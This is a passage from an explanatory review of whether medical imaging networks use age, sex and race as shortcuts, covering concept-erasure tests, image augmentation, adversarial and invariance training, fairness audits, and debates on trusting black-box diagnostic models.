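| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

Encoding age made the networks less fair only when age helped predict fluid in the training data. Among networks that encoded age about equally strongly, the average slope was 0.0384 after training on the skewed data and 0.0016 after training on the balanced data. The larger slope is a 47% change in the odds per decade of life, which would raise a detection rate of 80% to about 85%. Brown and colleagues describe it less precisely as a 47% disparity in performance.

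ShorT deliberately changes how strongly a network encodes age, but it doesn't cleanly separate a shortcut from an overlap between ageing and disease. Reducing the age information in the features may also remove signs of disease that resemble ageing, which could also change the error rates at different ages. On the original data, weaker age encoding made the networks slightly fairer but also less accurate, which fits either explanation.

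Brown's team partly avoid the problem by defining the attribute's effect as a shortcut when it harms fairness without considerably improving accuracy. The user decides how much improvement is considerable.

The conclusions of tests for shortcuts can also depend on small differences in correlation. In a network that diagnosed skin conditions, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the network detected acne less often in older people. The correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.18, just short of statistical significance, so the team concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause. For the original X-rays, the same team had treated a correlation of 0.22 as evidence of a shortcut.

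### Removing age and sex from matched patients

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Ritvij Sharma tried to separate the two explanations without retraining the network. The test relies on concept erasure, which removes an attribute from the features of a finished model. It works as follows:

1. Average the features of patients aged 60 or over and subtract the average for younger patients. The result is the direction in which features change with age. Do the same for men and women:

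$$d_{\text{age}}=\mu_{60+}-\mu_{<60},\qquad d_{\text{sex}}=\mu_{\text{men}}-\mu_{\text{women}}$$

2. Make the two directions perpendicular and of length 1, call them *u* and *v*, and subtract from each patient's features *x* whatever lies along them:

$$\tilde{x}=x-(x\cdot u)\,u-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

3. Train a simple disease classifier on the original features and another on the altered ones. The cost of erasure is the fall in AUC:

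$$C=\text{AUC}(x)-\text{AUC}(\tilde{x})$$

4. Pair each patient who has the disease with one of the same sex, and within two years of the same age, who does not. Repeat the first three steps on these pairs alone.
5. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the matched patients 20 times, and measure the cost each time. Subtract the average to get the excess cost:

$$E=C_{\text{matched}}-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}C_{\text{shuffled},k}$$

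6. Repeat with 20 different random pairings, and average the results.

Step 4 is the core of the test. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer help predict who is ill, so a classifier gains nothing from using them. If the original drop in accuracy came from a shortcut, it should disappear. If glaucoma itself makes an eye look older, erasing age should still remove some of the evidence for glaucoma. Step 5 is needed because removing any two directions can lower accuracy a little.

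Sharma applied the test to glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs, and to enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs in the NIH X-rays. Using three foundation models for each of these four tasks gave 12 settings. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Disease and dataset | Pairs | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
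| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 316 | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 79 | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart, NIH | 1,494 | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0002 |
| Fluid around the lungs, NIH | 3,030 | 0.013 to 0.022 | −0.0003 to 0.0004 | −0.0004 to 0.0004 |

Erasure lowered accuracy in all 12 settings. Matching on age removed the drop for PAPILA and for fluid. A small excess drop remained for enlarged hearts in all three models, and for glaucoma in ODIR-5K in one model, RETFound, which was trained on 1.6 million retinal images. That drop disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. Almost every patient still had a match, so smaller samples don't explain the change.

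After matching, no excess was above 0.005, the smallest Sharma estimates the test can reliably detect. The paper concludes that a demographic shortcut best explains the loss in performance in every setting.

Sharma also tried *LEACE* (2023), an erasure method that stops any linear classifier from recovering an attribute. It too lowered accuracy in PAPILA and the X-rays, by up to 0.124 in PAPILA. This is not strong independent confirmation, because Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) that methods that erase the same directions lead to identical predictions from a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights. The two methods here differed mainly because Sharma gave LEACE each patient's exact age instead of splitting patients at age 60.

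### Planting a known answer

Finding no overlap means little unless the test would detect one. Sharma therefore altered the data to create cases with a known answer.

One check added confounding by age by selecting younger healthy eyes from ODIR-5K, which widened the age gap between people with and without glaucoma from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, the drop in performance after erasure rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess drop in age-matched pairs barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, so matching had removed the added confounding as intended.

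Another check used invented diseases that depended partly on a patient's true age, which gives a classifier a pure age shortcut. The test falsely detected an overlap in three of six attempts with DINOv2, a model trained on ordinary images, and in none with RETFound. The estimate of the test's resolution comes from these false excesses, which reached about 0.005.

To create an overlap between disease and age, Sharma shifted the features of sick patients along the age direction, so that the disease itself made them look older to the model. The table gives the results after matching on age and sex.

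| Features | Shift, in standard deviations | Cost, all patients | Excess in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound, glaucoma | 0 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| DINOv2, enlarged heart | 0 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

The test worked well on the X-rays, where even the smaller overlap produced an excess twice the resolution. It was much less sensitive on the retinal photographs, where the smaller overlap nearly quadrupled the performance loss from erasure but produced an excess of only 0.004, below the resolution. The test could therefore have missed an overlap large enough to explain all of RETFound's original loss of 0.022.

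According to Sharma, the response was weak because the classifier can recover much of the erased signal from correlated features. In another version of the check, which defined the disease by RETFound's estimate of an eye's age, the test found no overlap.

The evidence from PAPILA is even weaker. The resolution of 0.005 comes from experiments on the much larger ODIR-5K, and PAPILA's 79 pairs were too few to match on sex. In one check on an earlier layer of DINOv2, the margin of error for the matched cost ran from −0.029 to 0.033, which is wide enough to include an overlap several times larger than 0.005.

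The main results also concern only what a linear classifier can use. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, a more flexible model could still recover the erased information. With RETFound's features from ODIR-5K, a small neural network identified patients aged 60 or over with an AUC of 0.72 both before and after erasure, so a diagnostic model with a more flexible final layer could still rely on age.

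### Disease signal in the age direction

Even if there were no overlap, erasure could reduce the model's accuracy without the model having used a shortcut. If sick patients in the dataset are older, the difference between old and young patients includes some of the difference between sick and healthy ones.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the formula for an attribute with two values, such as being over or under 60:

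$$d=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Here *d* is the direction that erasure removes, and *q* is the share of patients with the disease. The directions *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> show how features vary with age among healthy and sick patients. The shares of healthy and sick patients who are over 60 are *ρ*<sub>0</sub> and *ρ*<sub>1</sub>, and their average features are *μ*<sub>0</sub> and *μ*<sub>1</sub>. The last term points from healthy to sick. If the two groups' average features differ, this term is zero only when the same share of each group is over 60.

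For example, suppose one feature measures disease and averages 2 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones. Another measures age and averages 1 in old patients and 0 in young ones. If 80% of the old patients and 20% of the young ones are sick, the disease feature averages 1.6 in old patients and 0.4 in young ones. Subtracting the young patients' averages from the old patients' gives a supposed age direction of (1.2, 1), which has a larger disease component than age component.

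Erasing it leaves only the combination

$$\text{disease}-1.2\times\text{age}$$

On this score, old sick patients average 0.8 higher than young healthy ones, instead of 2. A classifier that used only the disease feature would get worse, even though it never used age. In matched pairs, half the patients of each age are sick, so the age direction contains no disease signal and erasing it does not make the classifier worse. In Sharma's test, this same result counts as the sign of a shortcut.

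In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma had already found a related problem with text. When they removed a concept from a classifier that did not use it, the classifier either became less accurate or began to use the concept.

He's team found evidence of the same problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from New Zealand. They tried to erase information about chest tubes from the features of networks that detect a collapsed lung. The lung was collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without one. Ordinary erasure lowered accuracy. The team then removed only the differences between images with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear classifiers, even though tubes were about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as after ordinary erasure. Most of the loss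 must therefore have come from erasing signs of the collapsed lung rather than information about the tube.

Sharma's results for cataract may be another example. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012, and the drop disappeared after matching on age, as it did for glaucoma in PAPILA. Yet the paper describes cataract as a disease "without a shortcut", because the models still detected it with an AUC of about 0.96 in matched pairs. A network can recognise such an obvious disease with little help from age, so a good explanation for the drop is that the age direction also carries disease signal.

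Separate evidence suggests that the models do use age in PAPILA. Among healthy eyes, the glaucoma scores rose with age, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.30. An overlap between the signs of ageing and glaucoma could also cause this, because healthy cups widen with age. But an ophthalmologist compared the ten healthy eyes with the highest RETFound scores to the ten with the lowest, and she estimated nearly the same average cup-to-disc ratio for both groups (0.35 and 0.37). The high-scoring group was 15 years older. Its photographs were also poorer, so the model may have responded to haze from ageing lenses.

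Further training on PAPILA raised the correlation between RETFound's score and age in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, but hardly changed the model's AUC. An age shortcut is therefore likely in PAPILA. It is less certain in the other datasets, where the main evidence is a drop in performance that disappears after matching.

Researchers could calculate the age direction from healthy patients alone and then remove it from everyone, which would rule out the problem that He's team identified. If accuracy still fell, the model must have been using age or signs of disease that resemble aging.

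### Age as a base rate

It is also debatable whether using age to diagnose glaucoma deserves to be called a shortcut. Doctors use it too, because it changes how likely the disease is before anyone looks at the eye. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{glaucoma})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{no glaucoma})}$$

Suppose an optic disc has an appearance that is ten times as common in eyes with glaucoma as in healthy eyes, at any age. Using the British rates for treated glaucoma, the chance of disease given this appearance is about 3% for a person under 60 and 51% for a person over 80. A model that gave both people the same probability would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

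Requiring a test to flag the same share of two groups can also force errors. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* cites a proof that the test's error rates in the two groups must then add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is between them. For these two age groups, that minimum is about nine percentage points.

But a base rate is useful only where it is accurate. In PAPILA, 6% to 7% of eyes from people under 60 had glaucoma, compared with 42% to 47% of eyes from people aged 70 or over. With those rates, the same disc would imply about a 41% chance of glaucoma in the younger group and 89% in the older one. A model that learned these rates would greatly exaggerate the risk in an ordinary population, so its use of age can fairly be called a shortcut. A model that learned the correct rates for the people it will be used on would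 avoid this error, though a single threshold would still produce more false alarms among healthy old people.

An image score that includes the base rate for a patient's age can mislead, even if the base rate is correct. A doctor who treats the score as evidence from the optic disc, and then raises the estimate because the patient is 85, counts age twice. It therefore helps to know how much an image adds to age. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* makes the same point about Alzheimer's disease, where age matters for diagnosis but researchers want to know whether a brain scan adds anything. In Sharma's data, adding RETFound's glaucoma score to age and sex raised the AUC by 0.20 in ODIR-5K and 0.10 in PAPILA, so the model was doing much more than estimating age.

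The base-rate argument is weaker for race, because racial differences in disease prevalence can vary between hospitals. Brown's team treat race as a social construct, so they would count almost any use of it as a shortcut. When they applied ShorT to enlarged hearts in CheXpert, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal error rates for Black and White patients (correlation 0.47). Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

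Sharma did not test race, and neither retinal dataset records ethnicity. Researchers could run the matched test on MIMIC-CXR by pairing sick and healthy patients of the same race, sex, age and X-ray view. They would need to compare error rates as well as AUC, because the drop in AUC that Kim's team found after removing race was too small to explain with the matched test.

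## Attempts to remove demographic information

Researchers who want fairer diagnoses have tried to remove demographic information, either by altering the images or by changing how a network learns from them. These attempts also test whether a network needs that information to diagnose disease. If it diagnoses disease just as well without a cue, the cue was not necessary. The network may still have used the cue, because a network can switch to a second cue when the first disappears, as Hill's knee networks did. The test also shows little if the information survives in a form that the researchers did not check for.

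### Distorting the images

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried augmentation, which means training a network on randomly altered copies of images. Mild augmentation is routine, but the team altered 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR drastically, rotating them by up to 90 degrees, slanting them by up to 45 degrees, shrinking them to as little as 40% of their size and making them bulge with a fisheye effect. They trained and tested one set of networks on intact images and another on distorted ones.

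| Prediction | AUC, intact images | AUC, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Race (Asian, Black, White) | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.71, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Age (under 40, 40–60, 60–80, over 80) | 0.97, 0.83, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.68, 0.58, 0.82 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

Augmentation made race prediction much worse, though it stayed well above chance. The average AUC for detecting ten findings fell only from 0.744 to 0.724. By the squared-gap measure, augmentation removed about 70% of the networks' evidence that a patient was Black and about 18% of their evidence for disease. This comparison is rough, and the diagnostic network had an easier task if its test images were unaltered. Still, diagnosis seems to need little of the information that makes race easy to predict.

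The size of the drop is also a clue to what the race networks detect. Lost detail is unlikely to explain it, because even the smallest images were about 90 pixels wide, and Gichoya and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.90 or more with 80 × 80 images. Slanting and bulging also change the angles and relative sizes of body parts. This would disrupt cues such as collarbone height, which Lang's team found using generated images. Breast tissue remains recognisable in a slanted image, which may be why sex prediction barely declined.

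Another possibility is that race and age take more examples to learn when every image has a different shape. Researchers could test this by comparing networks trained only on rotated images, which keep their proportions, with networks trained only on slanted ones.

The team had equalised the histogram of every X-ray, which makes all grey levels roughly equally common. This should remove most of the differences in grey-value counts from which Burns's models predicted race. The AUC on the intact images was still about 0.95, so networks do not need those differences to predict race.

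The evidence that augmentation made diagnosis fairer is weak. The reported gap in error rates shrank by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The racial gap fell from 0.055 (uncertainty range 0.010 to 0.100) to 0.052 (0.007 to 0.097). The gap in AUC shrank slightly between racial groups but grew slightly between age groups and between the sexes.

The improvements were larger for brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, where the gap in error rates fell by 53% between age groups and 31% between the sexes, but the test set had only 243 scans, many of them repeat scans of the same people. Neither age nor sex was significantly linked to Alzheimer's in the data, so a demographic shortcut would have done little to improve a network's predictions.

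### Cropping and masking the lungs

Sutariya and Petersen tried gentler changes to chest X-rays. One, CLAHE, evens out contrast separately in small tiles of the image. Another crops the image to a box around the lungs, and a third masks everything except the lungs and a narrow margin. They trained networks to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR and used a frozen-feature test to measure how strongly the networks encoded race. They repeated each experiment five times and also tested the networks on 51,627 CheXpert images from Stanford.

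| Method | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUC, Boston | Diagnostic AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

The paper recommends cropping because it reduced race encoding at Stanford and barely affected diagnosis. But cropping did not reduce race encoding in Boston at all. The layer that predicted race was trained on Boston images, so the Stanford result shows only that the layer transferred less well to Stanford when the images were cropped. Masking made diagnosis, as well as race prediction, transfer less well, so the lower race AUC with masking may only mean that the network performs worse at a new hospital.

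Cropping affected race prediction more than diagnosis, which suggests that some of the race cues that work at both hospitals lie outside the crop box, perhaps in the shoulders and neck. A marker specific to one hospital would not have helped at the other. The location of these cues also fits the earlier finding that the top of the image contains the most race information.

Reducing the encoding of demographic information did not reliably make diagnosis fairer. At Stanford, cropping lowered the average racial difference in diagnostic AUC from 0.078 to 0.068, but masking, which reduced encoding the most, left it almost unchanged at 0.079. In Boston, cropping slightly increased the difference, from 0.033 to 0.035.

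All the race AUCs are low because they were computed from the features of networks trained to predict disease, not race. Sutariya and Petersen also note that their baseline was already strong, since it used only frontal views and mild augmentation, so preprocessing might achieve more with a weaker baseline.

### Changing what the network learns

Other methods leave the image unchanged and try to keep demographic information out of the features. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the patient's group from the features, while the disease network learns features that make those predictions fail. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, instead gave one network two outputs, one for disease and one for demographics. They penalised correlation between the features used for each output, and made the disease features of similar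 patients from different groups more alike.

One study compared several methods on four diagnoses in CheXpert, dividing patients into eight groups by age, sex and ethnicity. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group the network performs worst on. FairREAD separates out the demographic information but gives it back to the network for the diagnosis.

| Method | Gap in error rates (percentage points) | Diagnostic AUC | Accuracy of predicting sex from the features |
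|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.4 | 0.838 | 86.2% |
| Adversarial training | 15.7 | 0.818 | 86.0% |
| GroupDRO | 12.4 | 0.821 | 85.6% |
| FairREAD | 19.4 | 0.821 | |
| Sun and colleagues | 10.9 | 0.834 | 82.5% |

The new method narrowed the gap by almost a third with little loss in AUC, but most of the demographic information remained. GroupDRO also narrowed the gap, yet sex was still almost as easy to predict as before. A network can therefore become fairer without losing much demographic information, so removing that information may not be the main reason the new method narrowed the gap.

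Adversarial training did much better in the study by Yang and colleagues. It closed large gaps between age groups in how often models missed an enlarged heart. It also came closest on average to the fairest model available across 42 combinations of new dataset, diagnosis and demographic attribute. The team concluded that removing demographic information may be the key to keeping models fair at new hospitals.

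That explanation is doubtful because adversarial training often fails to remove demographic information. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training at eight strengths on CheXpert. Other models could still predict sex from the features with an AUC of about 0.95, even when the gap in error rates was as small as 3 percentage points.

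The team also ran 51 trials of other removal methods on one diagnosis, training each once. After erasure with LEACE, sex was still predictable with an AUC of 0.96. Another method, Obliviator, hid sex almost completely but lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.84 to about 0.75. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because they removed demographic information only partially. Weakening this information a little can make a network less likely to learn unreliable patterns, without destroying what it needs for diagnosis.

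### How removal can create bias

Gichoya and colleagues objected to removal on practical grounds. They had failed to isolate the race signal, so they thought that making a network "colorblind" might be impossible. The large drop after augmentation suggests that they underestimated how much the signal could be weakened, but so far they appear to be right that it may be impossible to eliminate. Gichoya also co-wrote the augmentation study.

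Parikh and colleagues object to removing demographic information completely, even if it is possible, because doing so makes a model flag the same share of each group, which forces errors when disease rates differ. If 30% of men and 20% of women have a disease and the model flags 25% of each, it misses the disease in at least 5 of every 100 men and wrongly flags at least 5 of every 100 women.

The reason is that each group's features are a mixture of those of its sick and healthy patients:

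$$p(z\mid a)=\pi_a\,p(z\mid \text{sick},a)+(1-\pi_a)\,p(z\mid \text{healthy},a)$$

Here *z* is a patient's features, *a* is the group and *π<sub>a</sub>* is the share of that group with the disease. Even if illness looks the same in men and women, the two mixtures of sick and healthy patients differ because the share who are sick differs. Making the mixtures identical, which the paper calls marginal invariance, forces the network to treat equally sick men and women differently.

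A weaker requirement, class-conditional invariance, makes the features match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. The network can then flag more men than women if more men are sick, while missing the same share of sick patients in each group. The features still match if the disease becomes more or less common, provided that the appearance of sick patients and of healthy patients doesn't change. Marginal invariance can break down when a model moves to another hospital where disease rates differ.

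To test the argument, the team removed half of the CheXpert images showing women with edema (fluid inside the lungs). Edema then appeared in 20.5% of the women's test images and 30.9% of the men's. The team applied fair normalizing flows at various strengths to make the features match. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

| Training | AUC for sex from features | Diagnostic AUC | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates | Gap in risk estimates |
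|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.839 | 14.7 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| Marginal, medium | 0.63 | 0.835 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Marginal, strong | 0.62 | 0.830 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Class-conditional, strong | 0.60 | 0.834 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

The last column compares the sexes by how far the average estimated risk was from the true rate. With strong marginal invariance, the average estimate was about 27% for women and 28% for men. This exaggerated women's risk and understated men's, which is the new bias expected from the argument.

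The error rates support the argument less well. Strong marginal invariance made them more equal than ordinary training did, and medium-strength marginal invariance did nearly as well as class-conditional invariance. The results for enlarged hearts were similar. The harm was much clearer in data without images. In a Dutch census used to predict who had a high-level occupation, marginal invariance lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates between men and women from 5 to 31 percentage points.

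The X-ray results are therefore a good argument against complete removal when disease rates differ between groups, but not against partial removal. Models trained in the ordinary way encoded sex far more strongly than diagnosis required. Reducing the AUC for predicting sex from 0.98 to about 0.6 lowered the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.01 in most versions. The team recommends limiting demographic information to what accurate and fair diagnosis requires.

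Class-conditional invariance can hide differences in severity between groups. If men with edema tend to have more severe cases than women with edema, making their features match would mean that the same features represent more severe illness in men than in women.

### Keeping the information and checking the results

The alternative is to let a network encode demographic information and judge the network by its results for each group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend this approach, with audits by race, sex and age and models designed to equalise outcomes. It suits cases where a characteristic itself affects the disease. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should rely on sex only as much as its true effect justifies. They leave the people who deploy a model to decide whether it may use race as a proxy for causes such as poverty.

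GroupDRO shows that using demographic information can work, but FairREAD's wide gap between groups shows that simply giving a network this information may not help. The gap can also close through "levelling down", where the better-served group gets worse diagnoses. An audit therefore has to report each group's error rates as well as the difference between them.

Unlike audits, augmentation doesn't need demographic labels, which many datasets lack. Hospitals can even use it without retraining a network, as Wang and colleagues did by averaging a network's predictions over twelve distorted copies of each X-ray. Without labels, however, a hospital can't tell whether augmentation has made diagnosis fairer.

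Removing demographic information can also help one group and harm another. When Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age from BiomedCLIP's features, the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 narrowed greatly. But the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over, which had been 2.7 percentage points below that of the largest age group, was 3.5 points above it after the erasure. These figures are averages of only three training runs, so the reversal is uncertain, but an audit of only the youngest patients would not have shown it.

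## Trusting a model whose evidence cannot be named

An audit can show whether a model diagnoses each group equally well, but not how it reaches its diagnoses. A hospital that relies on audits therefore trusts a model whose evidence nobody can name. Banerjee and colleagues thought race prediction made such trust especially risky, because doctors who check a model's work would not notice racial bias.

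### The oversight argument

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models can detect a patient's race from a medical image.
2. Radiologists cannot.
3. If a model's errors followed race, radiologists who checked its answers would therefore not notice.

The preprint concludes that human oversight is "of limited use" against this problem. The published paper's abstract leaves out the scenario in which a model misclassifies every Black patient, but still warns of "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging".

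Networks can be trained to predict race from medical images, but hospitals use networks trained to detect disease, which encode race less strongly and may not rely on it. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They inferred this from their own results and earlier reports of unequal diagnosis, and acknowledged that their study established no new disparities. A model could detect race and diagnose some groups less accurately without one causing the other.

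The conclusion holds even if a model can't detect race. It can still miss more patients in one group because their illnesses are harder to detect, and radiologists would find that pattern just as hard to notice.

The claim that radiologists cannot detect race has less support than the claim that neural networks can. The main text of the published paper reports no test of radiologists and relies on what radiologists generally believe. A later study compared a model with three radiologists and found that the model encoded more demographic information. But doctors can sometimes learn to see differences they have overlooked. Ophthalmologists could not tell men's retinas from women's until Delavari's team trained them for about 15 minutes. Similar training would be harder for race, because nobody has established which features to teach.

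A radiologist doesn't need to know a patient's race to see that a model has missed pneumonia. If a model misdiagnosed every Black patient in MIMIC-CXR, about one patient in six would get a wrong answer, and radiologists who read the images themselves would soon stop trusting it. But they might not realise that the affected patients were all Black, and a smaller difference between groups would be much harder to notice. If a hospital used the model to decide which images doctors read first, a patient whose disease it missed could also wait a long time before anyone caught the error.

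### Counting errors by group

Noticing a racial pattern takes many patients, even for someone who knows each patient's race. Suppose a model misses a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of the sick patients in one group and *p*<sub>2</sub> in another, and the second group has *k* times as many sick patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an audit needs about

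$$n=\frac{7.84\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)/k\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

sick patients from the first group. If the model misses 25% of sick Black patients and 20% of other sick patients, and 5% of patients are Black, *n* is about 614. If one patient in ten has the disease, the hospital needs data on roughly 123,000 patients, almost twice as many as CheXpert collected at Stanford in 15 years. A gap of ten percentage points would still take about 34,000.

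No radiologist could notice a five-point gap from experience, and many hospitals could not detect it from their records. Several hospitals could pool their data, but the gap may differ from one hospital to another.

An audit also needs correct diagnoses, because if the labels contain doctors' mistakes, a model that makes the same mistakes can appear accurate. For at least a sample of patients, auditors could instead take the diagnosis from CT scans or later medical records, which may reveal disease that nobody saw on the X-ray.

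Auditors also have to know which group each patient belongs to. Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* suggests that AI could distinguish groups within broad categories such as "Asian" and help evaluate the care those groups receive. But errors in predicted labels would hide part of any gap between groups. In the earlier example of a race-prediction network with an AUC of 0.98, fewer than half of the patients it flagged as Black were Black. If auditors used its labels, a five-point gap in missed diagnoses would appear to be about 2.4 points.

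The oversight argument therefore applies to doctors who check one image at a time, but not to human oversight in general. Banerjee's team also recommended audits, a form of human oversight that does not require anyone to see race in an image.

### Whether testing is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors trust these drugs because experience and trials have shown they work. Theories about how a treatment works have also often been wrong. London therefore thinks accuracy should take priority over explanation, as long as doctors use a system only for tasks on which researchers have validated it.

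The comparison with drugs has limits. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but an X-ray varies with the scanner, its settings and the patient's position, so good results at one hospital are weaker evidence that a model will work at another. Drug trials also usually measure whether patients get better, while most studies of image networks measure agreement with labels on stored images. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that patients benefit when a hospital uses the model. These differences are reasons to test models more strictly, but they don't make it necessary to explain what evidence a model uses.

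Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations of single predictions can give doctors false reassurance, and they recommend thorough validation instead. Suppose a heat map for pneumonia highlights part of a lung. The network may have responded to cloudy tissue there, to the edge of the heart or to a pattern that people can't see. A doctor will tend to assume it was the cloudy tissue, because that is what a doctor would look for, so the map is reassuring whether or not the network used sound evidence.

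An explanation can still be a useful warning, for example when a heat map for pneumonia highlights the corner of the X-ray. Methods that examine many images can also expose a bad cue. In one case, generated images showed that a classifier responded to eyeliner. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help developers examine a model, but they object to using them to justify a decision about one patient.

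In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects black box models for important decisions. She points out that an explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She recommends models whose reasoning people can follow from the start, because people can then spot bad evidence before it causes harm.

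Chest tubes illustrate why it helps to know what evidence a model uses. Suppose a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a tube and 50% in patients without one. If 80% of the test patients have tubes, it detects 86% overall. In an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, it detects only half. Testing the model separately on patients without tubes would reveal the problem in advance, but only if someone thought to do it. Anyone who could see that the model relied on the tube would know to run that test.

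The main difficulty with Rudin's proposal is that the best image models often use features nobody can name. In retinal photographs, named features explain only part of how well networks predict sex or detect swelling of the macula. Rudin disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, and describes networks that compare parts of a new image with examples from their training data. These comparisons show which examples a network treats as similar, but not always whether it matches them by shape, brightness or texture.

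London and Rudin disagree mainly about how well testing can cover the conditions a model will operate in. How well it can do so depends partly on what the model is for.

### A risk score based on predicted age

A hospital might use the gap between predicted and actual age as a risk score to choose which patients to offer a heart check. The score would be useful if patients with large gaps were more likely to fall ill or die than others of the same age. Follow-up can test this directly, and a record of death doesn't depend on how a radiologist labelled the patient's X-ray. If the score gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of dying within ten years, about 100 deaths would be expected. Chance would usually keep the number between 81 and 119, so 150 deaths would show that the score underestimates the risk for these patients.

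London's argument works well here. Doctors don't need to know whether the network uses the aorta or the collarbones, as long as the score predicts deaths among patients like theirs and improves on predictions from age and other known risk factors. Studies have linked the gap to mortality, but there is limited evidence that it adds much to those factors.

Rudin's concern applies mostly to change over time. By the end of a ten-year study, the hospital may have different scanners and treatments. If the network adds years when it detects a pacemaker, and doctors begin to implant pacemakers in healthier people, the score will exaggerate those people's risk. The hospital could detect some problems sooner by comparing the ages the network predicts for the same patients from X-rays taken on the old and new machines. A consistent difference would mean the score needs adjusting.

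Using the score can also change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of them will die than the score predicted, so an accurate score will look too pessimistic. Past treatment can mislead a model during training too. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a model that learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Using the model to send them home would have removed the care that protected them. The researchers found the mistake because they could read the model's rules. Testing the model on similar patients would not have exposed it, because the mistake would have made the predictions more accurate.

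Doctors can therefore use a tested risk score to help decide who gets extra attention, but they cannot safely use it to decide who gets less care unless researchers have studied what happens when doctors act on it. They would also need to know more about what the score is based on before using it to choose a treatment or to tell a patient that their body is ageing quickly.

### A diagnostic model that encodes race

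Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a diagnostic model works equally well for different racial groups. Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups that make up 95% and 5% of a hospital's patients. A model that detects it in 80% of sick patients in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one detects 79% overall. London's standard of tested reliability is therefore adequate here only if it means reliability in each group.

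The hospital needs the rates of missed disease and false alarms for each group, at the threshold it will use. It also needs to measure them on its own patients, because Yang's team found that a model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. Haoran Zhang, who helped lead that study, advises hospitals to test outside models on their own data, and to train their own when they have enough data, according to Trafton.

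These tests differ from those for the risk score because missed diagnoses are harder to discover than deaths. Following up every patient with a low risk score shows how many died. A disease the model missed may never enter the patient's record, so someone has to look for disease again in the patients with "no finding" to discover the model's misses.

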